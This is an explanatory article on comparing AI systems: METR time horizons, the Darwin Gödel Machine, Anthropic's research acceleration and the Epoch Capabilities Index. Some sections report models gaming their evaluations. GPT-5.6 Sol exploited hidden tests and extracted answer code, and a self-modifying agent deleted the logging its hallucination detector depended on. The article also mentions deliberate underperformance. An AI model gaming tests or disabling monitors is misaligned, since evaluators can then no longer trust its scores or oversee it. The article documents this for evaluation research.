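The unequal effort settings matter most for the claim about cost. Companies don't define these settings on a common scale, and on ARC-AGI-3 the older Astra had cost more at xhigh than at max. Fable might have scored almost as well at a lower setting for much less money, which would make Astra's cost advantage smaller than twentyfold. Testing both models at several settings and plotting score against cost would show whether Astra was better at every budget or only at the one OpenAI chose.

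## GPT-5.6 Sol and METR's time horizon: comparing by length of task

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. The measure puts very weak and very strong systems on one scale. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that GPT-2 could do tasks that took programmers about two seconds, and GPT-5 could do tasks that took them about three hours. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated.

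### From human times to a curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Two successes of 30 and 120 minutes give 60 minutes. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its quality checks.
2. It tries the AI model on a small separate set of tasks to choose a harness and fix faults that would make the model fail for irrelevant reasons.
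3. The system attempts each task six times, within limits on time and tokens.
4. Software and human reviewers look for cheating, and METR rescores the runs affected.
5. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time.

The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

- t is the time that a skilled human needs for the task, and p(t) is the system's probability of success.
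- h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half.
- β is the slope. Each doubling of task length lowers the natural logarithm of the system's odds of success by β.

This is the same kind of formula that Chatbot Arena uses for votes, with a task in place of the second model. To find the horizon for another success rate q, solve for t:

t = h × 2^(−ln(q/(1 − q))/β)

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can score them automatically. The horizon measures how hard tasks are for people, not how long the AI system works. AI systems are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete. Even at a system's 50% horizon, its success rate varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, whose horizon METR gives as 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people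 between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Choosing the success rate

The order of two systems can depend on whether the evaluator reports the 50% or the 80% horizon. Suppose that model A has a 50% horizon of 240 minutes and a slope of 0.6, while model B has a 50% horizon of 180 minutes and a slope of 1.0. The odds at 80% are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so the 80% horizons are

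A: 240 × 2^(−1.386/0.6) = 48 minutes

B: 180 × 2^(−1.386/1.0) = 69 minutes

Model A leads at 50% and model B leads at 80%. The full curves show why:

| Human time for the task | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's chance of success | 92% | 77% | 50% | 23% |
| Model B's chance of success | 97% | 83% | 40% | 8% |

The curves cross at about 117 minutes, where both models succeed 65% of the time. Someone who can easily check each result and try again might choose A for its occasional successes on long tasks, but someone who needs short jobs done reliably would do better with B. At a 99% success rate the difference would be larger still, with horizons of about 1 minute for A and 7 minutes for B. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

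Equal ratios between time horizons also don't mean equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for a machine rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model with a 25-minute horizon may be only slightly more capable than one with a 5-minute horizon.

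### Too few long tasks

To find the task length at which a system fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the system fails. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In a March note, METR (2026) reports that no task in the suite takes more than 30 hours and identifies the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice in the analysis.

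Time horizon estimates quickly become unreliable near the top of the scale, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6. By April, METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is so high because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where it would start to fail. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

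On 3 March, METR had also corrected an error in how its curve fitting used regularization, a penalty that keeps the values in a statistical fit from becoming extreme. If the penalty makes a curve too flat, it can lengthen a strong system's estimated horizon. Suppose a system succeeds on 60% of eight-hour tasks. Its success rate falls to 50% at 10.6 hours if the slope is 1.0, but at 12.8 hours if the slope is 0.6. The correction probably explains why Becker gave 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and the chart later showed 12.

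The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis without treating these times as exact. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time (how long the leading horizon takes to double) changed by less than 10% in every variation. If all human times are 50% too short, all horizons are also 50% too short, so the ranking of two systems and the ratio between them stay the same. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR hired stronger programmers for the harder tasks, which would bias the trend.

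### Three results for one model

METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids to get a better score. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same harness. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

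| How METR treats a cheating run | Sol's 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

When cheating counts as failure, the figure measures how often Sol completed tasks within the rules when it had the chance to break them. An employer who would reject dishonest work has reason to prefer this figure, but it can understate Sol's ability, because Sol may have cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly.

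Counting cheating as success shows how often Sol can get a passing score by any means. That is useful for measuring how well Sol finds loopholes, but a pass obtained from leaked answers is not evidence that it can do the work.

The runs that remain after discarding those in which Sol cheated are not a random sample. If Sol cheated mainly when it was stuck, the remaining runs are disproportionately on tasks it found easy, and the 71-hour estimate is too high.

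An invented example shows how the three rules can produce such different horizons. Suppose a system makes 60 attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in 15, fails honestly in 15 and cheats in 30. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the runs with cheating, and 75% if cheating counts as success. If the curve has a slope of 0.6 and no other tasks affect its position, the corresponding horizons are 4.5, 16 and 57 hours. If the system had been unable to cheat, anywhere from none to all of those 30 runs might have succeeded, so its honest success rate could be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

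METR does not consider any of its three figures for Sol a robust measurement. The 270-hour figure is far above the 16 hours at which its suite stops being reliable. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of that interval is almost 900 times the lower end. The 11.3-hour figure looks more plausible but depends on reviewers having caught the cheating. METR adds that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.)

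Sol's rank depends on the rule for scoring runs in which it cheated. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a time horizon of 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The 270-hour figure would put it far ahead of both. Even under METR's usual rule, the confidence intervals for Sol and Opus 4.6 overlap almost completely, so the test can't show which is more capable.

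### Some models cheat much more than others

Models cheat at different rates, which could make rankings under any of the three rules unfair. In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, released CheatBench, which measures how often models take illegitimate shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives a rate of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest of any model. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came next at 39%. The rate was 75% for DeepSeek and Gemini and 78% for Grok.

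Differences of this size can reverse a comparison. Suppose model G succeeds in 50 of 100 runs and never cheats, while model H succeeds honestly in 40, cheats in 30 and fails in 30. Model G leads by 50% to 40% if cheating counts as failure. Model H leads by 70% to 50% if cheating counts as success, and by 57% to 50% if the evaluator discards the cheating runs.

CheatBench rates can't be used to correct METR's horizons, because a model that often cheats on one set of tasks may cheat less on another. For example, according to Transformer, OpenAI estimated that Sol did something users would strongly object to, such as inventing research results, in about 1 in 400 coding tasks taken from its employees' work. The rate was this low even though the category is broader than cheating on tests.

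Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, told IT Brew that developers can sometimes control cheating with simple instructions such as "Do your own work". Evaluators who compare models therefore need to give them the same rules as well as the same tasks. They also need to report how many runs they rescored.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests of public models on work that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the old suite, along with some that are more open-ended.

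*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon of the leading models now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth in a year. METR's earlier chart showed it doubling every four months, which is eightfold growth in a year.

Human times are hard to collect for tasks this long. Lee calculated in April that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, because METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour. Many experienced programmers would also have to leave their jobs to take part. Estimating the times avoids this expense but adds a source of error. If METR's estimates for the longest tasks are twice the true times, a horizon in that range will be about twice as long as it should be. The error would affect the ranking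 of models less, because they all attempt the same tasks.

Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers judged. In another, they rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if a design can meet METR's minimum standard and still not be worth using.

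METR had already begun to rely less on the time horizon. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 on five tasks, which included competing to train a small language model quickly and rating conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic, which a time horizon based on self-contained programming tasks could not show.

Training is one likely reason for the difference between the two kinds of task. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well when software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to take, where success may be unclear for months. The same difficulty affects measurement, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who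 was not surprised by the weak results, welcomed the more creative tests but thought much more work was needed.

### Horizons at work

On the day of METR's update, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI systems can do in real jobs. He used figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their own staff's use of AI, and found that the systems were 80% successful on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure would have been lower if Naam had not allowed for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the tools.

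Naam predicted the models' 80% horizons from their scores on a general capability index, using the past relationship between that index and METR's measurements. His predictions were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than one would expect from extrapolating METR's chart.

The benchmark-based prediction is an extrapolation, so part of the gap could arise because the relationship between the index and the time horizon no longer holds for the newest models. By Naam's rule, five index points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so the prediction would have to be off by about 25 points to explain the whole gap.

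OpenAI's *Research acceleration* has enough data for a rough check. The first two rows of this table are OpenAI's estimates of how often AI agents completed research tasks on their own. The last two rows come from drawing a METR-style curve through each month's two success rates, using task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two task-length ranges.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
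|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the implied 80% horizon rose by less than a third. A curve through two points is unreliable, and the 80% values are well outside the range of the data. Still, the calculation suggests that Naam's choice of an 80% success rate makes progress at OpenAI look slower than a 50% rate would. The gap remains even at 50%, since a 40-hour working week is about 18 times the implied 50% horizon for October.

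Some of the remaining gap exists because METR and the companies count human time differently. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience but usually don't know the project, so a two-hour task in its suite is one a new employee could finish in two hours. Someone who knows the code might need far less time, and Naam acknowledges that the difference could be as much as tenfold. Dividing his gaps by ten would leave factors of about 3 for OpenAI and 4 for Google.

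METR and OpenAI also measure success differently. METR uses software to check whether the result passes, whereas OpenAI estimates how often an agent finishes a researcher's task without human help. METR has found that AI systems do substantially worse when people judge the whole result, as the maintainers did with patches from SWE-bench Verified. Real requests are often vague or depend on earlier conversations, while METR writes its tasks to include everything a newcomer needs.

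Success rates inside OpenAI also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. A company could therefore raise its average success rate without changing models by giving agents more monitoring and less infrastructure work.

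A change in the mix of tasks can also hide progress. OpenAI warns that its staff may have delegated different tasks as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If researchers gave the agents harder work in October than in March, the success rates would understate the improvement. METR avoids this problem by giving every model tested on a suite the same tasks.

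Much of Naam's criticism matches what METR itself says about its measure. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a system can do eight hours of an experienced professional's normal work, and that the benchmark's tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. The disagreement is mainly about growth. If the horizon on real work stayed 33 times shorter than the benchmark horizon, and both doubled every 3.6 months, the real-work horizon would reach any given length about 18 months after the benchmark horizon did. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would make the delay much longer.

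In its original paper, METR looked for slower progress on somewhat more realistic tasks. It found little evidence of this, but did not rule it out for the work needed to automate software engineers' jobs. OpenAI's figures cover that kind of work more directly, though only for a few months and with a changing mix of tasks. Having people judge a fixed sample of real assignments by the same standard each time would be a better test of whether the gap is growing.

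The internal figures are much less useful for comparing one company's systems with another's. OpenAI's 16 minutes and Google's 9 come from different employees doing different work, and Naam describes an upward adjustment only for OpenAI, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are better.

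## The Darwin Gödel Machine: comparing systems that change themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding system that rewrites its own harness to become a better programmer. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0% while its language model stayed the same. Anyone who compares such a system with another has to decide which version to test and how much time and money it may spend changing itself first.

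The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Jürgen Schmidhuber set out the design in *Goedel Machines*. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test, because in practice most changes to an AI system can't be proved beneficial.

### How the system changes itself

The starting agent was deliberately simple. It consisted of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The system then went through 80 rounds, each of which produced one new agent:

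1. The program picks a parent from an archive, which at first holds only the starting agent.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the record of a task that the parent failed, including the task's hidden tests, and proposes one general improvement to the harness.
3. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, edits its own code to make the improvement. The result is a new agent.
4. The program tests the new agent on coding tasks.
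5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive. On SWE-bench about half of them could, and the program discarded the rest.

The choice of parent is partly random. For an agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children, the weight is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children has a weight of 0.12, so the program is slightly more likely to choose the weaker agent. This lets the search return to versions that looked unpromising. The lineage that led to the best SWE-bench agent twice passed through a version that scored worse than its parent.

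The improvements were ordinary software engineering. Later agents could view part of a file and replace a single passage. They also tried a task several times and used a model to pick the best attempt.

### The gains and what they cost

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, using OpenAI's o3-mini to solve the tasks. The system's score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

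Testing every agent on a whole benchmark would have cost too much. On SWE-bench, each new agent attempted 10 tasks, and the agents that could still edit code attempted 50 more. Only agents that solved over 40% of these and ranked in the top two attempted another 140. Of the 200 tasks, 153 come from Django and the rest from two other projects, so the 50.0% score was measured on a narrower range of software than the full benchmark includes.

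The best agent from the Polyglot search scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, over seven points more than on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, which suggests that the 50 tasks were not simply easier. Some of the difference is probably due to the same selection effect that can inflate the score of the best of many private variants on Chatbot Arena.

One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The better agents cost more to run than the starting agent, so part of the gain came from spending more on each task. The system had roughly caught up with OpenHands, a human-designed open-source harness that scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks with the same model.

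To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers ran versions with one part removed or changed. The Polyglot scores here are for the 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always changes the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always changes the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

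In one reduced version of the system, the starting agent made every change, so the agent doing the editing never improved. The SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, so the evidence for self-improvement is the further 11 points that the full system gained. Both versions ran for the same number of rounds, but the reduced one cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full system. A larger budget might not have closed the gap, since the reduced version's gains had already tapered off. It is also hard to tell how much of the gap is due to chance. Three Polyglot runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but Zhang and colleagues give no such figure for the reduced versions.

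The new harnesses also improved scores on a benchmark they weren't developed on. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. The best agent from the Polyglot run made a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%.

### A version that gamed its measure

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the system's goal to preventing made-up tool calls. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result, such as a report that all tests had passed, without using any tool. The researchers scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it prevented this in three tasks. Their detector relied on markers that the harness added to the log whenever the model used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had made up the call.

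One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 by removing the code that added the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The detector then had nothing to find, even if the model kept inventing tool calls. Another agent scored 1.67 without gaming the measure, partly by deleting invented calls from the model's output. A ranking by score would put the agent that disabled the detector first.

The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that gaming was more common when the code was visible. In the main experiment, they checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign that agents had memorized answers. This check is important because SWE-bench has faulty tests.

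### Three meanings of "more capable"

A system that changes itself can be ahead in its score at the start, in its score after a fixed budget for self-change, or in its rate of gain. Suppose that three invented systems each spend $10,000 on improving themselves:

| System | Score at the start | Score after $10,000 | Gain per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 55% | 0.5 points |
| Q | 40% | 60% | 2 points |
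| R | 20% | 50% | 3 points |

P has the highest score at the start, Q has the highest after $10,000 of self-improvement, and R improves fastest. Someone who needs a system today should choose P, while someone who can afford to spend the $10,000 should choose Q. If the rates of improvement stayed constant, Q would overtake P at about $6,700, and R would catch up with Q at $20,000, when both would score 80%.

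Rates of gain seldom stay constant, so R's lead in that column is weak evidence that it will ever be the best system. A system with a low score may improve quickly by gaining an obvious tool it lacked, then slow down. The starting score also matters, because a five-point gain removes a tenth of a system's failures if it starts at 50% but half of them if it starts at 90%.

### An agent's score and its descendants' scores

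The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores because its designers assumed that a better programmer would also be better at improving its own code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. They also examined a similar system, SICA. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the best SICA agent so far makes the next change.

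A correlation of 1 would mean that an agent's own score perfectly predicted its best descendant's score. The correlations that Wang and colleagues found were much lower:

| What predicts the best descendant's score | 60 SWE-bench tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score, Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Agent's own score, SICA | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Pooled score of the agent's line, Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.626 |

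Even with a correlation of 0.444, an agent's own score accounts for only about 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the figures for the Darwin Gödel Machine are 0.406 and 0.357. Noise probably explains part of the weak relationship, because a score based on a few dozen tasks measures an agent imprecisely.

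The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses each parent by pooling an agent's results with those of all its descendants. Suppose that agent X solves 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants solve 18 of 50, while agent Y solves 4 of 10 and its descendants solve 29 of 50. X itself scores higher than Y, but the pooled success rate is 40% for X's line and 55% for Y's, so the program is more likely to choose Y. To avoid inflating the correlation, Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant.

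They then compared the three methods from the same starting agent, with 800 attempts at benchmark tasks for each method. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent scored 40%. The best agents scored 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50.0% for SICA, which ran into repeated errors before it had used half its attempts. Because the methods shared a starting point, ranking them by final score must give the same order as ranking them by rate of gain.

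The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is two tasks out of 60, which could easily be chance. The order was the same on Polyglot, where the scores were 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4%, but those gaps are small too. The saving in computing time is clearer, with the Huxley-Gödel Machine using 517 CPU-hours on SWE-bench and the Darwin Gödel Machine using 1,231. Some of the saving comes from running many tests and changes at once, and CPU-hours don't include running the language models.

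Wang and colleagues also claim that their system designed a harness as good as the best human ones. A longer search on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks raised GPT-5 mini's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks, the resulting harness scored 57.3% with GPT-5. SWE-agent, a human-designed harness, scored 56.7%, but with a different model, Claude 4 Sonnet. When both harnesses used GPT-5 mini, the evolved one scored 40.1% and SWE-agent 39.6% on the 207 tasks not used in the search, a difference of one task. These results support the claim that the two harnesses are roughly equal on this benchmark. The evolved harness also solved about 11 more of those 207 tasks than the harness the search started from, so the improvement extended to tasks outside the search.

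### Newer self-changing systems

Both machines keep some parts of the process fixed, including the rules for choosing a parent. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a newer system, Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure by which it changes itself. Such a system's rate of improvement could change during the comparison. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), by Changzhi Liu and colleagues, presents another successor, which uses a method they call comparative evolution.

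Live-SWE-Agent, which appears in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), changes its own tools while working on a task, so its test score already includes some self-improvement. To compare it fairly with a fixed system, an evaluator would have to include the time and money it spends building tools in the totals for each task.

### People and agents as improvers

People still make most of the changes to AI systems, so it matters how well agents do this work compared with people. METR's 2024 benchmark, RE-Bench, tested human experts and AI agents on the same research engineering problems. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress*, METR designed the problems so that most experts could make progress in eight hours. The agents did better when both sides had two hours, but the experts did better with longer budgets, which is a real example of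 budget curves crossing.

METR later used RE-Bench in its time horizon measurements. Time horizons have since grown rapidly, but they don't measure how much a system gains from extra time, so they can't show whether agents now beat experts on longer time budgets. In November 2026, CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of model training.

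### Elicitation

An evaluator who writes better prompts or builds better tools is also changing the system. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows how much this can alter a ranking. Zhang and colleagues put other models into the harness that the system had developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and tested them on the 200 SWE-bench tasks:

| Model | Starting harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
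| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The starting harness kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet from showing most of what it could do. With that harness, it scored slightly below o3-mini and looked no better than its predecessor, but with the evolved harness it led o3-mini by 26.5 points.

The evolved harness may favour Anthropic's models, since the system developed it with one of them. A harness that works well for one model can help another only slightly. The harness the system developed for o3-mini on Polyglot more than doubled o3-mini's score, but raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's only from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%.

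A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, that the evaluator's prompts and tools were poor, or that the model underperformed deliberately. Evaluators can investigate by training the model further. If a little training raises the score sharply, the model probably had much of the ability already, although it may also have learned something new.

With closed models, outsiders depend on what the developer tells them. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its capability measurements were not misleading. Such answers are useful evidence, but OpenAI has an interest in the result.

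### Anthropic's rate of improvement

AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. This is a much larger version of the same loop, and it changes the models' parameters as well as their harnesses. On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on how much using models this way had sped up progress at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October and had access to internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models.

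METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes these findings (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors). On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

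METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about this estimate. If progress has doubled in speed and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The statistical interval doesn't cover every source of error. According to Infobae, METR warned that the index consists of easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Suppose an index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, a ratio of 1.9. If the normal earlier rate was 13 points a year, the ratio would be about 1.5. METR also thought its estimate could be too low if automating more research speeds up progress further.

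Staff estimates were higher but much less reliable. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the informal polls behind this figure as very weak evidence, partly because faster work by individuals need not speed up the whole company as much. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

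Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR's independence and access still make its judgement better evidence than the company's word alone.

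The estimate also depends on models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in its technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. According to The Indian Express, three of these finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that, judging by the public models alone, Claude Mythos could have been a single jump in an otherwise unchanged rate of progress.

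METR compared Anthropic only with its own past, so a doubled rate of improvement doesn't show that the company is ahead of its competitors. Public rankings can't show which company is ahead either, because they leave out every company's unreleased models. Two companies whose public models score the same could be using very different models internally.

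## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's benchmark scores into a single number for general capability. Epoch AI, the research organization that publishes it, draws on 41 benchmarks. The index allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark, including models released years apart.

### Missing scores and saturated tests

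Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so few can distinguish between old models as well as between new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which set out the method, gives two examples. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Testers also seldom run every model on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs.

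Schools have a similar problem when students sit different exams. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, deals with it by estimating the difficulty of the tests together with the ability of the students. Epoch does the same for benchmarks and models, using this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its index score.
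- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty.

Chatbot Arena fits the same type of curve to votes, and METR fits it to task lengths. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4, ARC-AGI and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks).

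| Model's index score | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% requires a gain of about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. WeirdML therefore separates similar models less sharply but remains useful over a wider range.

### Linking two models through a third

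Suppose that model A has taken only an easy benchmark and model B only a hard one. A third model, L, has taken both.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | Not tested |
| Model B | Not tested | 40% |
| Model L | 90% | 25% |

To find how far a model is above or below a benchmark's difficulty, solve the formula for C − D, with s as the score:

C − D = ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

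If both slopes are 0.1, L is 22 points above the difficulty of the easy benchmark and 11 points below that of the hard one, so the hard benchmark is 33 points more difficult. A is 4 points above the easy benchmark and B is 4 points below the hard one, so B leads A by 33 − 4 − 4, or 25 points, despite its lower raw score. The formula predicts that A would score about 5% on the hard benchmark.

The comparison of A and B depends on L's scores being sound. If L had seen some of the hard benchmark's answers in training and scored 40% on it instead of 25%, the two benchmarks would appear only 26 points apart. B's lead would fall to 18 points, although neither A nor B had changed.

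In the real index, many models usually link the benchmarks, so one bad score matters less. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so adding results for other models can slightly shift a model's index score.

### What a difference means

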